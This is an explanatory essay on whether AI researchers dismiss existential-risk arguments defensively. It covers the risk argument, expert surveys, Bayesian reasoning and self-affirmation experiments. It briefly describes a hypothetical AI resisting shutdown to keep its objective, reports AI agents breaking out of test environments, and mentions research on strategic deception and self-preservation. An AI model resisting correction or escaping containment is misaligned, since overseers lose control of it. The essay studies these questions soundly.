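# Identity threat and defensive reasoning when technical experts hear AI risk arguments

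## What the identity-threat explanation claims and what would test it

The identity-threat explanation is a hypothesis about why some artificial intelligence researchers reject arguments that their field could cause a catastrophe. It holds that they judge these arguments more harshly than the arguments deserve because they imply something unwelcome about the researchers themselves. The disagreement it tries to explain exists even among the field's leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out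 humanity. A gap in technical skill can hardly explain this disagreement, which is one reason people look for a psychological cause, as Bengio has done for his own earlier doubts.

### The argument and the objections to it

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the best-known version in steps. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so its objective will differ somewhat from their intention, much as King Midas's wish for gold left him with nothing to eat. Whatever the objective is, staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the objective unchanged will help the system achieve it. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. A system that can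 improve its own design might then quickly surpass human ability. When its developers notice the mismatch and try to shut it down or alter it, it resists, because it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off. If it also plans and persuades far better than people do, they probably cannot regain control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, collected 14 similar chains of reasoning from 12 speakers.

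Sceptics reject different steps in the argument. LeCun doubts that AI will suddenly leap in ability. According to *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually across many areas, that present systems are not clever enough to control people, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. He blames bad engineering of closed test environments for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The AI Futures Project's rebuttal of their work, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, lists among their theses that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that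 people can control it without first giving it the right goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker once wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and he still disputes forecasts of extinction in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that AI is already doing harm but argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

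Rejection can also be partial. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and engineering research better than the best human scientists. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 35% that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many respondents must have held both sceptical and worried opinions. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for machine learning experts in general.

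### Why the argument could threaten people who build AI

Identity threat is information implying that a person, or a group they belong to, is less good or competent than they believe. The idea grew out of self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988. *Reconciling Self-Protection with Self-Improvement* (Sherman and Hartson, 2011) describes the self as a collection of roles, values, group memberships, beliefs, goals and relationships, any of which can come under threat. It quotes Steele's view that people try to keep seeing themselves as "adaptively and morally adequate".

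The AI risk argument could trouble a career researcher both morally and professionally. If it is right, the researcher's years of making systems more capable have brought a disaster nearer, and so has the work of their teachers, students and co-authors. It also implies that the researcher, an expert on these systems, missed the most important fact about them, while philosophers and bloggers who had never trained a model saw it. For someone whose standing rests on understanding the technology, this may be harder to accept than the moral implication.

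Some evidence suggests that believing the argument is distressing. Forlini relays a *Financial Times* report that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about distress because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. But these people took the danger seriously, so their distress leaves open whether anyone else rejects the argument to avoid feeling the same way. A builder's identity also doesn't explain the scepticism of Pinker, who does not build AI. One could say that he has a different identity at stake because he wrote a book about human progress, but if a threatened identity can be attributed to every dissenter, no evidence could show that the explanation is false.

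*The Psychology of Self-Defense* (Sherman and Cohen, 2006) describes several ways people can respond to such a threat. They may accept the information and change; dismiss, deny or avoid it; or steady themselves by turning to another source of worth. Defensive reasoning is a form of dismissal in which people judge evidence more harshly because its conclusion is threatening, not because the evidence is weak. Readers may be doing this if they demand a worked-out scenario for AI risk but would never demand one for an equally speculative argument that AI will cure cancer.

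Defensive reasoning is one kind of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with directional goals search memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and don't notice how selective the search is. They adopt the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

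Kunda's constraint makes defensive reasoning hard to identify in experts. A machine learning researcher knows a great deal about the limits of AI systems and can quickly build a respectable case against an AI risk argument. A researcher who rejected the argument defensively would raise competent technical objections, quite possibly the same ones an unthreatened colleague would raise. Those objections would be as strong or as weak as the colleague's, because the motive behind an objection does not make it wrong.

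### Self-affirmation and identity-affirming framing

If threat distorts judgement, relieving the threat should improve it. Writers on persuasion confuse two different ways of doing that. The first, self-affirmation, is an exercise meant to make a threat easier to bear, usually by writing about a valued part of one's life unrelated to the message. In an experiment Sherman and Cohen describe, participants wrote about a value they had earlier rated as important, such as their friendships or their sense of humour, and recalled three or four occasions when it had made them feel good about themselves. They then read the threatening material, which was unchanged.

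The affirmed value has to lie outside the threatened domain. *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015) explains this by proposing that a threat narrows people's view of themselves and an affirmation widens it again, so the threat looks smaller. The psychologist Clayton Critcher reports that affirmations work better outside the threatened domain. An AI researcher could therefore write an essay about music or family, but praise for the researcher's publications would not qualify and might be a reminder of what is at stake.

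Identity-affirming framing means presenting a claim so that accepting it fits the audience's values and role. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of winning conservatives over to climate policy by appealing to the protection of God's creation. An attack on capitalist growth would put them off. Someone addressing AI researchers might present loss of control as an unsolved engineering problem that needs people with their skills. The opposite, confrontational framing, presents the claim as an accusation against the audience or its work.

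Unlike self-affirmation, framing changes the message itself. Suppose that researchers agree more readily that "loss of control is an unsolved engineering problem" than that "your work will probably kill everyone". They may feel less threatened by the first statement, but it also claims much less, so even a calm reader would find it easier to accept. Comparing the two statements could help a campaigner choose between them without providing any evidence about defensive reasoning.

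### Other reasons to reject the argument

The simplest rival explanation is honest disagreement about the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible". The two available studies of autonomous replication disagreed, and the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in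 AI development, so a sceptic who calls the experimental evidence thin is agreeing with people who don't want to play down the danger.

The review does not justify confident dismissal either. Its verdict rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. It covers models only up to mid-2025, and it does not refute the theoretical argument. After reviewing the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, the researcher Rose Hadshar concluded that it is "hard to be extremely confident" either that the risk is large or that there is none (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Informed people can disagree widely on such a question even when nobody's self-image is involved.

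Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. They might worry more if they knew the argument better, or they may have found it implausible early on and seen no point in reading further. The sample also inflates the correlation, since most of its safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship and were bound to be both well informed and worried.

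Financial interest may also play a part. LeCun founded an AI company, AMI Labs, after leaving Meta, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically minimised the risks of their products. Financial interest can bias a sincere judgement. Hutmacher and colleagues count material incentives among the directional goals, although they also report an argument that such goals distort reasoning only to the extent that they affect a person's self-concept. Financial interest can also lead an employee to say less than he believes, without changing his judgement. Anonymous answers should reveal what he withholds, but they would not show whether a sincere belief is defensive.

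Finally, people may dislike what the argument seems to require. In Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing AI development, and someone who expects a slowdown to do great harm may look harder for flaws in the argument for it, as experiments on other disputed risks have found. There is a hint of this in Field's data, where respondents rated the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs on a five-point scale. Those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it gave it 1.8. But the belief could just as well cause the preference, because someone who thinks the off switch will work has a good reason to want AGI soon.

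### How much an argument should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, helps to show what an observer can and cannot infer from a researcher's rejection. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use it in its odds form. For a claim H and a piece of evidence D:

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

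The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. An argument can be evidence in this sense because a strong case that survives criticism is easier to build for a true claim than for a false one.

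A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe has odds of 1 to 19. If the reader then meets an argument and judges its likelihood ratio to be 3, the odds become 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. The table compares this reader with other readers of the same argument.

| Reader | Chance before | Likelihood ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
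| Finds the argument fairly strong | 5% | 3 | 13.6% |
| Defensive, gives it no weight | 5% | 1 | 5.0% |
| Honest sceptic, finds it weak | 5% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Has already heard and weighed it | 5% | 1 | 5.0% |
| Finds it fairly strong but began with more doubt | 1% | 3 | 2.9% |

The defensive reader and the honest sceptic end up with probabilities less than one percentage point apart, so a survey that asks for a rough probability could not distinguish them. In conversation, both would say that the argument had not convinced them. Rejecting the argument does not, on its own, show how a person reasoned.

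The two bottom rows make it even harder to diagnose bias from stubbornness. Both come from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, which uses the same model to criticise experiments on political reasoning. People who have heard an argument many times may rightly give it a ratio of 1 on the next hearing, because they have already taken it into account. Most AI researchers in late 2026 have presumably met some version of the AI risk argument. The reader who began at 1% gave the argument the same weight as the reader who reached 14%, but still finishes as a sceptic.

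Kahan's group locates any fault in the source of the likelihood ratio. A reader who wants accurate beliefs takes it from standards of evidence that do not depend on the answer. Under confirmation bias, he takes it from what he already believes. Under motivated reasoning, he takes it from what he wants to believe or what his own social group believes. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are hard to tell apart in practice because people mostly believe what suits them. They can be distinguished on a new topic, where someone may have loyalties but no opinions yet.

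### How reliance on prior beliefs can resemble bias

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other finding that they do not. Each side rated the study that agreed with it as better conducted and came away more certain of its original view. For decades psychologists cited this result as a plain case of irrationality.

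Jern and colleagues showed that people with different background beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without making a mistake in reasoning. In their example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith has black, so he concludes that Jones is.

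The death penalty result can be read in a similar way. Suppose a participant believes that researchers tend to find what they expect to find, and that most of them disagree with him. He would then expect a study to contradict his view whether or not he is right, so a study that does is only weak evidence against it. A study that supports his view is stronger evidence, because he would assume it went against what the researchers expected. After reading one of each, he should be more confident in his view, and so should an opponent who thinks the researchers' bias runs the other way.

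Much the same could happen with AI. LeCun told Forlini that many people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Someone who believes this should give less weight to alarming demonstrations from safety researchers, and will look defensive to a colleague who trusts those researchers. The belief has some support where published findings are concerned. Uuk and colleagues say that their own set of studies probably contains too many striking positive results, because null results attract less attention. This leaves open how much less weight the demonstrations deserve and how the sceptic came to distrust the field.

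Kunda reports that by the 1970s critics could already reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as the effect of ordinary prior beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues call this problem observational equivalence and describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes. Participants stated what they believed about a policy's effects and, separately, whether they supported the policy. They then judged the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. It is probably most sensible to expect the same of AI researchers, although, as Hutmacher and colleagues add, people may hold a belief because they want it to be true.

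Psychologists disagree about what an unbiased response would be. Some hold that a person with well-founded views is right to look harder for flaws in a study that contradicts them. Others hold that a reader should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it finds, because their quality does not depend on the result. By the second standard, many honest sceptics about AI risk are biased, and so are many people who worry about it.

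### Varying the threat while the argument stays fixed

An experiment can get further than observation if it changes only how threatening the argument feels. Sherman and Cohen reason that if affirming an unrelated part of the self weakens a person's usual response to a threat, then that response was serving to protect the self. To apply this to AI, an experimenter would randomly assign researchers to write about either a value that matters to them or something neutral. Everyone would then read and rate the same AI risk argument. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in prior beliefs, knowledge, salaries and politics. Under the rival explanations, the groups' ratings should not differ, because writing about a personal value such as friendship doesn't teach anyone what instrumental convergence means, add evidence about AI risk, or make a slowdown more attractive.

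In an invented example, 30 of every 100 researchers are defensive readers who would judge the likelihood ratio to be 3 if they felt no threat, and the other 70 are honest sceptics who judge it to be 1.2. All of them start with an estimate of 5%. After the neutral essay and the argument, the average is about 5.7%. If the affirming essay removes the threat entirely, the defensive readers go to 14%, the sceptics end up where they did after the neutral essay, and the average rises to about 8.2%. The gap between the averages shows that some of the rejection was defensive and roughly how much, but not which researchers were defensive.

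Randomly assigning people to read a welcome or an unwelcome version of a message doesn't isolate the effect of motivation if the versions also differ in how believable they are, given what the readers already know. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs for this flaw. In one, people read about identical methods that reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either a friendly or a hostile source. An experiment that credited the AI risk argument to Hinton for half the readers and to an unknown philosopher for the rest would have the same flaw, because Hinton's opinion about neural networks is itself evidence.

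Self-affirmation avoids this problem but has others. For example, the essay might just put people in an agreeable mood. To check, the experimenter can include a bad argument for the same conclusion, which affirmed readers should still reject if they have become less defensive rather than merely agreeable. Recruiting people with the same training who do not build AI for a living would also help. If the threat comes from seeing oneself as someone who builds AI, the essay should affect them less.

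A difference between the groups would still not show that the argument is sound, because calm readers can also be wrong. A null result would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that there was no defensiveness to remove or that ten minutes of writing about friendship is too little to offset a threat to a whole career. The design also measures only how people read the argument during the study. A researcher who dismissed the argument defensively ten years ago, and has relied on that judgement ever since, may now read it calmly but start from a very low prior.

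## Experiments on self-affirmation before threatening information

Since the late 1990s, psychologists have run dozens of experiments in which people affirm themselves before facing unwelcome information. Most of the participants were university students, and most of the messages concerned health or politics. The experiments therefore test the general mechanism behind the identity-threat explanation, not its application to AI researchers. Some early experiments reported very large effects, but later work has found much smaller effects on average, and often none on political topics.

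### Steele's theory and the standard procedure

*The impact of self-affirmation on health cognition, health behaviour* (Harris and Epton, 2009) illustrates Steele's theory with a smoker who reads about the dangers of smoking. She could think about her strengths as a mother instead of finding fault with the information or trying again to quit. Smoking would then matter less to her overall view of herself, so she would have less need to dispute the evidence. According to Steele, this works because people mainly want to preserve their sense of worth as a whole and can leave some threats to it unanswered.

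He concluded that self-affirming thoughts "should make it easier to be objective about other, self-threatening information". *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) contrasts this prediction with two older ideas. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people resist contrary evidence because inconsistency is unpleasant, and feeling like a good friend doesn't resolve an inconsistency about the death penalty. Research on self-esteem had found that people who think well of themselves are harder to persuade, which suggests that an affirming exercise would make people more stubborn.

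In a typical experiment, participants first rank about ten values or personal qualities unrelated to the message they will see later. A randomly chosen half then write for five to fifteen minutes about why their top-ranked value matters to them and a time when it was important. The control group writes about why a low-ranked value might matter to somebody else. Everyone then reads or watches the same threatening message, usually in what they believe is a separate study, and reports how convincing it is, whether it applies to them and what they intend to do about it.

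Researchers have to choose the control task carefully, because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues had the control group in one experiment list everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours.

### The founding experiments

Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, gave 60 women at Stanford University, 28 of whom drank coffee, an article that linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease and described the disease as a precursor to breast cancer. In this study the affirmation came after the article, and the women rated statements about a value instead of writing an essay. They then answered, on nine-point scales, whether they believed in the link and how important it was for women to cut down on caffeine. The table gives the average of the two answers.

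| | Control task | Affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 4.15 | 7.23 |
| Other women | 6.22 | 5.81 |

In the control group, the coffee drinkers, who had the most reason to worry, were less convinced than the other women. Among the affirmed women, the coffee drinkers were more convinced. Affirmation made no significant difference to the women who had no coffee habit to defend, so it did not simply make everyone more agreeable. Affirmed coffee drinkers also expected to cut down on caffeine much more than unaffirmed ones did (6.10 against 2.73).

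The effect on coffee drinkers is suspiciously large, at roughly two standard deviations in a group of 28 people. If affirmation only removed a bias, it should have brought the coffee drinkers level with the other women, but it left them more convinced than those women. Either chance exaggerated the result or affirmation can bias people in favor of a threatening message. A later experiment with 84 participants, *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009), put the affirmation before a similar message. Affirmed coffee drinkers again viewed the message more favorably, and a word-recognition task suggested that the threat was more on their minds.

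Sherman and colleagues also measured behaviour. They had 61 sexually active students write a short essay and then watch a video in which people with AIDS described how they had caught it and what their lives were like now. Students whose essay was self-affirming rated their own risk of HIV higher than the other students did, and were more likely to buy the condoms that the experimenter offered at ten cents each. The purchases are harder than the ratings to explain as politeness towards the experimenter.

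Scepticism about AI risk is a belief, not a habit like coffee drinking. Cohen and colleagues studied beliefs that form part of a person's identity. In their first experiment, 72 students with strong views on the death penalty read a four-page report opposing their own side. Students who had written about a quality they valued responded more favourably to the report, on a measure that included their opinion of its authors, than a control group who had listed their meals. But they did not change their minds about the death penalty any more than the control group did.

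The researchers suspected that the essay was too weak, so they replaced it with flattery. They gave 80 students a test of "social perceptiveness", in which they interpreted photographs of people, and told about half of them that they had scored in the top 5%. The others received no score. Of the flattered students, 61.9% moved at least two points on a seven-point scale towards the report's position on the death penalty, compared with 39.5% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had changed both the exercise and the questionnaire after the first attempt failed to shift attitudes.

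In their third experiment, 64 students with strong views on abortion read a debate on the subject, did the writing exercise, and then rated the two advocates. Control students rated their own side's advocate 1.74 points above the opponent, and affirmed students 1.00 points above. Most of this reduction came from affirmed students judging their own advocate more harshly. They also rated the opponent slightly higher, but that difference was not significant. The harsher judgment is some of the best early evidence that affirmation does more than put people in an agreeable mood, because a good mood should not make people more critical of their own side.

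### Thinking about identity or about being rational

The effect of self-affirmation may depend on what people have in mind when they read the message. *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) begins with a pilot study of students who ranged from patriotic to openly unpatriotic. The students read a report that partly blamed American foreign policy for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experimenter either wore an American flag pin and described the study as being about current events, or wore a white lab coat and described it as being about rational judgement. Half of each group affirmed themselves by writing about a value they had lived up to, and the other half wrote about a value they had failed to live up to. Patriotic students rated the report lower than unpatriotic ones in every group except the one that had both affirmed themselves and seen the flag pin.

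A follow-up experiment with 43 patriotic students replaced the clothing with a questionnaire. Some students agreed with statements about standing up for their values, and others with statements about being objective. In the values group, affirmed students were more open to the report than those who had written about a failure (6.40 against 5.22 on a nine-point scale). In the objectivity group, affirmation made no significant difference (5.70 against 5.96). In later experiments, pro-choice students negotiated over abortion law. Affirmation led them to concede more when they were thinking about their convictions, but less when they were thinking about the need to compromise.

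If this pattern holds for AI researchers, affirmation may have little effect in a seminar or a technical survey, where the setting already reminds people to be rational. That would not show that they were reasoning impartially, because the lab coat in the pilot study left the bias in place and stopped affirmation from removing it.

People in the comparison group had just described a personal failure, which may have made them more defensive than usual. The affirmation may therefore explain only part of the difference between the groups. The samples were also small, with 35 students in the first negotiation experiment.

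### The average effect

Researchers who combine many experiments usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (Epton et al., 2015) combined 144 tests of self-affirmation and health information. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (Sweeney and Moyer, 2015) combined 16 studies in which people affirmed themselves before reading a threatening health message. The 95% confidence intervals in the table show the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

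| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effect size d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epton and colleagues | Acceptance of the message (34 tests, 3,433 people) | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Epton and colleagues | Intention to change (64 tests, 5,564 people) | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Epton and colleagues | Behaviour (46 tests, 2,715 people) | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Sweeney and Moyer | Intention to change | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |
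| Sweeney and Moyer | Behaviour | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 |

The relevant figure for AI risk arguments is the effect of self-affirmation on acceptance of the message, which is 0.17 standard deviations. An effect of this size would move an average person from the middle of the control group to about the 57th percentile. It is less than a tenth of the effect on coffee drinkers in the original caffeine experiment.

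The tests of acceptance averaged about 100 participants each, which gives an experiment only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. Most should therefore find no significant effect even if the effect is real. Those that do find one will tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in such a small sample. If journals also prefer significant results, the true average could be even smaller than 0.17.

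The larger effect on behaviour is puzzling, because if affirmation works by helping people accept a message, form an intention and then act on it, the effect should shrink at each step. Sweeney and Moyer also found that the studies with larger effects on intentions were not the ones with larger effects on behaviour. Affirmation may change behaviour in a way that has little to do with weighing evidence. Harris and Epton describe an experiment in which feelings of love and connectedness, rather than feelings about oneself, seemed to explain why affirmed smokers accepted a health warning. The experiment had only 27 participants, but if the finding is right, Steele's account of the mechanism is at least incomplete.

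A more recent meta-analysis, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), combined 129 tests and found small improvements in how people see themselves (effect size 0.32) and in their general well-being (0.29). This supports the first half of Steele's theory, that affirmation strengthens a person's sense of worth. The analysis did not cover whether affirmed people judge unwelcome evidence differently.

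### Where affirmation has failed

In *The Inability of Self-affirmations to Decrease Defensive Bias* (2015), 110 heavy-drinking students completed either an affirmation or a control task and then read a message about the risks of alcohol. Both groups came to see drinking as a more important problem, but neither raised its estimate of its own risk. Both cut their heaviest drinking by similar amounts over the next two weeks. An experiment of this size would usually miss the average effect of 0.17, so the result is weak evidence against that effect. It is stronger evidence against the theory's implication that people at high risk should benefit more than average.

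*Self-Affirmation Enhances Attentional Bias Toward Threatening Components of a Persuasive Message* reports a similar limit in another experiment with drinkers. Women read an article linking alcohol to breast cancer, and the researchers then measured whether threatening words from the article drew their attention. Moderately heavy drinkers shifted their attention towards the words if they had affirmed themselves and away from them if they had not. The heaviest drinkers showed neither tendency. This fits the suspicion that a short self-affirmation exercise is too little to offset a threat to a whole career.

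Affirmation may even backfire for people with low self-esteem. The 422 participants in *Understanding self-affirmation effects* (2021) read about the risks of excessive drinking. Affirmation reduced discomfort and increased acceptance of the message among those with high self-esteem, but did the opposite among those with low self-esteem. Relatively few participants had low self-esteem, so the harmful effect is less certain than the helpful one. Still, an average effect near zero could result from real effects in opposite directions.

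The most discouraging results come from politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart et al., 2022) combines 11 experiments by eight research teams. Lyons asked for studies regardless of their results and included every one offered. The experiments had between 130 and about 3,800 participants and covered conspiracy theories, climate change, hostility between parties and trust in news reports, among other subjects. None produced results consistent with the theory. The combined analysis compared affirmation's effect on the people it should have helped, such as strong partisans, with its effect on others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference was −0.019, with a confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083.

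The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published three of these experiments, on factual misperceptions, in 2019. Participants saw evidence about insurgent attacks in Iraq, American job growth or global temperatures. Affirmation did not consistently change how accurately they answered afterwards, even when the facts were unwelcome to their side.

The political results may not be final. Five of the 11 experiments gave participants nothing new to read, so they tested whether affirmation changes existing opinions, not whether it helps people take in an argument. In the largest experiment, participants could leave the writing task after 30 seconds. Some other results are favourable. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, reports that people who affirm themselves are more likely to accept corrections, even of beliefs tied to their identity.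 Lyons and colleagues themselves list a 2018 experiment with 509 participants in which affirmation affected how people responded to corrections about genetically modified food.

But Lyons and colleagues also point out that the earlier successes on political topics mostly came from small samples and depended on conditions that varied between studies. In one experiment affirmation worked when convictions were salient, and in another it worked for people with particular initial beliefs. Hardly any of these conditions had been retested. According to *Self-Affirmation and Prejudice Against Religious Groups*, affirmation has also had mixed effects on prejudice, reducing it in some studies, increasing it in others and having no significant effect in the rest.

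Defenders of the theory can explain almost any single failure. Harris and Epton's possible explanations include participants who were not defensive to begin with, weak arguments, too small a sample, and an exercise that did not affirm anyone. Researchers seldom check whether the exercise worked, because asking people how they feel about themselves may affirm the control group too. Most studies also infer that the message was threatening from the effect of affirmation on people's responses, rather than measuring the threat. Lyons and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the threat directly. An experiment on AI researchers could give some of them a version of the argument that blames a field other than their own.

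### More accurate or only more agreeable

These experiments show only that affirmed people more readily accept evidence that appears good, not that they judge it better. In the death penalty experiments, supporters read that murder rates had risen after states introduced executions, and opponents read that they had fallen. Affirmation made people more receptive to whichever report they received, so it must have led some of them away from the truth. The caffeine article was misleading too, and the experimenters had to correct it afterwards. The participants could not have known this, and it is reasonable to give some weight to what looks like published research.

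Health psychologists can often overlook the problem because smoking is dangerous, so a smoker who accepts a warning about it becomes better informed. A researcher who assumes that people also become better informed by accepting AI risk arguments is taking a side in the dispute.

A better test compares strong arguments with weak ones, since people who have merely become agreeable should rate both more highly. Correll (2000) ran such a test in *Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments*, and he, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna published research with the same design in 2004. Students watched two speakers debate a tuition increase, each using strong, moderate and weak arguments, and rated the arguments as they heard them. When the arguments opposed their own position, affirmed students rated strong ones higher than weak ones, but unaffirmed students did not. Affirmation reduced bias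 only among students who considered the issue important, as expected if it works by relieving a threat.

There is evidence that affirmation can improve judgement, but it does not always make people impartial. Harris and Epton describe an experiment by Reed and Aspinwall in which people read one passage supporting a link between caffeine and disease and another disputing it. Earlier testing had found the passages equally strong. Unaffirmed participants rated them as equally convincing, but affirmed participants found the passage supporting the link more convincing. Affirmation may have made them too critical of the reassuring evidence, and it could likewise make an AI researcher too critical of a good objection to an AI risk argument.

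Affirmation also affects people who have nothing to be defensive about. In *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007) showed students in Madrid a strong or weak advertisement for an invented mobile phone. The strong version described the phone as waterproof and shock-resistant, and the weak version promoted its clock and two-digit password. In the first experiment, 111 students did the writing exercise before seeing the advertisement. In the second, 73 students did it afterwards. The table shows how they rated the phone.

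| Writing exercise | Strong advertisement | Weak advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, before the advertisement | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Affirmation, before the advertisement | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Control, after the advertisement | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Affirmation, after the advertisement | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Affirmation barely changed the average rating in either experiment, so it did not make students more agreeable. It made them worse at distinguishing a strong advertisement from a weak one if it came before the advertisement, and better if it came afterwards. Briñol and colleagues attribute both results to confidence. Confident people see less need to study an advertisement carefully, but if they have already studied it, they trust their thoughts about it more. A third experiment randomly varied the timing and used only the strong advertisement. Affirmation beforehand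 lowered ratings from 5.6 to 4.7. Affirmation afterwards raised them from 5.1 to 5.7, although this increase was not quite statistically significant.

The phone experiments suggest that affirmation may affect even honest sceptics about AI risk, who have no threat to relieve. Sceptics who wrote the essay first might read less carefully and be a little kinder to an argument they would otherwise have recognised as poor. An experimenter could easily mistake this change for reduced defensiveness. Including a weak argument would help to expose the mistake, but AI researchers disagree about which AI risk arguments are weak. One solution would be to write two versions of the same argument, one with a plain statistical or logical error that both sides would recognise.

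### From students and patients to AI researchers

None of these experiments asked professionals to judge a technical claim in their own field. Video game players shown research on violent games may be a closer parallel to technical experts than coffee drinkers are, because they share an identity and know the subject, but they were not judging work they had spent their careers on.

The theory suggests that affirmation should work particularly well on committed experts. In the experiment with 43 patriotic students, those who saw being American as central to their identity were more open to the critical report after affirmation (6.48) than after describing a failure (5.35). There was no significant difference among students who considered it less important. Students who considered themselves well informed about foreign policy responded much like the others, which is mildly encouraging. But an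 undergraduate who follows the news has fewer counterarguments than a diplomat, and a sample of 43 is too small to rule out even a large effect of knowledge.

Timing may be a greater obstacle. Sherman and colleagues obtained their caffeine result by affirming women after they had read the article, and Cohen and colleagues used the same order in the abortion experiment. Four experiments in *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) suggest that affirmation may work only before a defensive response has begun. For AI researchers who dismissed the risk arguments years ago, a self-affirmation essay at the start of a new study may come too late.

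Researchers who take part may also guess the purpose of the procedure. The standard cover story presents the essay and the message as parts of unrelated studies, and Harris and Epton regard this concealment as critical. *Affirmed yet unaware* (2009) likewise warns that the effect may weaken when people notice the connection. Computer scientists asked to write about friendship before evaluating a paper on loss of control will probably wonder why, and some will know the technique. The purpose may be easier to conceal from students taking part for course credit.

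Health researchers can also identify who is at risk by counting cigarettes or drinks, without asking whether people feel threatened. Studies of AI researchers have no equivalent measure. Seniority, salary and years spent building AI systems might indicate how much of a person's identity is at stake, but they also correlate with expertise, and an expert may have better reasons for rejecting an AI risk argument.

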